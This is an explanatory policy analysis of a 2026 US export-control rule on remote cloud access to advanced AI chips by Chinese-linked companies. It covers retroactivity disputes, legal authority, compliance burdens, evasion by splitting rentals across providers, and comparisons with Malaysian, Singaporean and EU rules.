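In the most contentious part of the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that a 2023 licence requirement already covered some remote use. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another covered country. According to BIS, this applied if the covered company bought the chips itself, or if it was the data centre's "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50% of the total computing. BIS also says that companies that broke this requirement should report themselves.

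The 50% test can give the opposite result from the new limit. Consider two invented data centres that bought H100s in 2024 and already had a Chinese tenant in mind:

- One has 1,000 chips and rents 600 to the tenant. This is 9.5 million TPP, below the new limit, but the tenant has 60% of the computing. On BIS's reading, the original shipment needed a licence.
- The other has 10,000 chips and rents 2,000 to the tenant. The share is only 20%, so it passes the old test, but 31.7 million TPP is far above the new limit.

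National Law Review describes BIS's position as retroactive because the 2023 rule didn't expressly define "for an entity" to include providing the entity with the chips' computing power as a service. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable".

The rules and guidance issued since 2023 support the complaint. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the AI Diffusion Rule moved the 2023 requirement for the main category of chips into a different part of the regulations. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, companies couldn't tell whether the older requirement had been suspended too. BIS waited a year to clarify this. In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, it said that the older requirement still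 applied, but that bona fide data centre operators who were otherwise following the regulations didn't have to stop their ongoing activities (BIS, 2026).

A provider that read the 2009 opinion, the 2025 announcement and the 2026 guidance could reasonably have thought renting to a Chinese company was lawful. BIS has a better argument when the chips were intended for a single user from the start, because building a data centre entirely for one Chinese company is hard to distinguish from buying the chips on its behalf, even if the contract is for a rental.

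### The case for the rule

If a Chinese company can't buy 10,000 H100s but can rent them in Malaysia, the ban on sales makes training less convenient but doesn't prevent it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives addressing this gap as the rule's purpose. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for artificial intelligence.) BIS is mainly worried that rented computing could be used to train models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation.

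But renting chips has a security advantage over selling them, because they stay in somebody else's building, where the provider can record their use and switch them off. A government that wanted to observe Chinese AI development might prefer this to Chinese companies building clusters at home with Chinese chips. Under the licensing system, BIS could approve a customer on condition that the provider monitors its work. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 already attaches a related condition to some licensed sales in China itself, requiring the buyer to use rigorous customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access.

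### Does BIS have the authority?

WilmerHale thinks it unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule. BIS had advised that providing computing wasn't an export, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers. WilmerHale therefore finds it notable that BIS went ahead with the rule without the Act. BIS's announcement also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to act, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

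BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of its existing controls. This is quite persuasive for new shipments, because the exporter is physically sending a chip to a data centre, and export law has long restricted goods according to their intended use.

This argument is less persuasive for chips that a provider already has. If the Tokyo data centre signs a contract with Yulan, nothing crosses a border and the same company still holds the chips. Calling the contract a transfer comes close to regulating the service itself, which BIS used to consider outside its rules. A court could uphold the rule for new chips but reject this use of BIS's power over chips already abroad, which would make the rule much weaker for them.

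### Compliance and enforcement

Many companies with no Chinese customers will bear compliance costs because they have to establish that they have none. A chip seller needs the data centre's records, the data centre needs information from its tenants, and a tenant that resells computing or builds models for clients has to ask about them too. A provider with a few large customers can get this information by contract. A marketplace that rents out single GPUs within two minutes would find it much harder, although the rule would apply only if its covered customers together rented hundreds of H100s.

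These duties still apply when a company buys through a server maker in another country. The US de minimis rules can exempt a foreign product from export controls if it contains only a small share of controlled American parts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that these rules don't apply when a company knows of the forbidden use, so an NVIDIA GPU inside a foreign-made server is still subject to US controls.

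BIS can enforce the rule most easily against companies that want more American chips, as most growing cloud companies do, because it can refuse to let them have any. That threat is weaker against a data centre that already has all the chips it needs and sells mainly to Chinese customers. American officials also can't inspect the scheduler records of a data centre in another country on their own authority. They depend on the records sellers collect, the host government's cooperation and people who report their employers.

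A customer could also avoid the limit by structuring, which means splitting its order among several providers. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. Each would provide 11.9 million TPP, just under the limit, and would not know about the other nine. If the company used all 7,500 chips for one training run at 40% utilisation, it would perform 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Slow links between the sites would make that difficult, but the company could easily use the chips to train ten smaller models separately or to run a finished one. The linked data centres provision probably wouldn't apply, since it concerns sites that already work together as one system.

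### Data centres inside the United States

The rule doesn't apply to computing rented from a data centre in the United States. National Law Review explains that the rule covers exports and transfers in foreign countries, and that a chip located in the United States hasn't been exported. Kestrel could therefore rent its 2,000 H100s in Texas without triggering the new control, while the same contract in Tokyo would require a licence. Other laws, such as sanctions against particular companies, would still apply.

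This is an odd result for a policy meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies, and it might send some of the business to American clouds. A data centre in Texas is less worrying in practice, because US investigators can obtain its records with a court order and the government can pass laws that bind it directly. But the January 2024 proposal would have made American providers check their foreign customers, and no general requirement seems to have replaced it. If a provider in Texas never asked who owned Kestrel, Yulan won't appear in the records that investigators obtain.

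The Remote Access Security Act could fill this gap. It would apply to remote access by foreigners to any item under US export controls, which generally cover chips inside the United States. BIS would still have to write rules under the Act.

### Malaysia, Singapore and Europe

The American rule now requires a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any purpose, because BIS considers diversion more likely there. Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports listing the companies involved, the products and the quantities. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls on the chips they can buy.

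Malaysia's trade minister had already said in November that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. This would help officials notice if imported chips disappeared, since missing GPUs draw no power. It wouldn't show whether a tenant was a Malaysian bank or a Chinese AI company, because a GPU uses about the same electricity for either.

American rules can require two licences for a provider in Singapore. If the provider isn't American-owned, its supplier needs a licence to send it advanced chips. Once the chips are installed, the provider needs a second licence if it gives covered companies access above the limit. An American cloud company's data centre in Singapore can avoid the first requirement but not the second.

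The EU AI Act's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP puts duties on the company that develops a model, wherever it rents its chips. It doesn't require the provider to find out whether a tenant is approaching the threshold. The American rule puts duties on whoever supplies or holds the chips, and these depend on the tenant's ultimate parent and how much hardware the tenant can use. A French start-up could train a model above the European threshold on 10,000 H100s in Frankfurt without involving BIS, as long as it wasn't working for a covered company. If Kestrel used the same chips for a day just to run a finished model, the provider would need an American licence.
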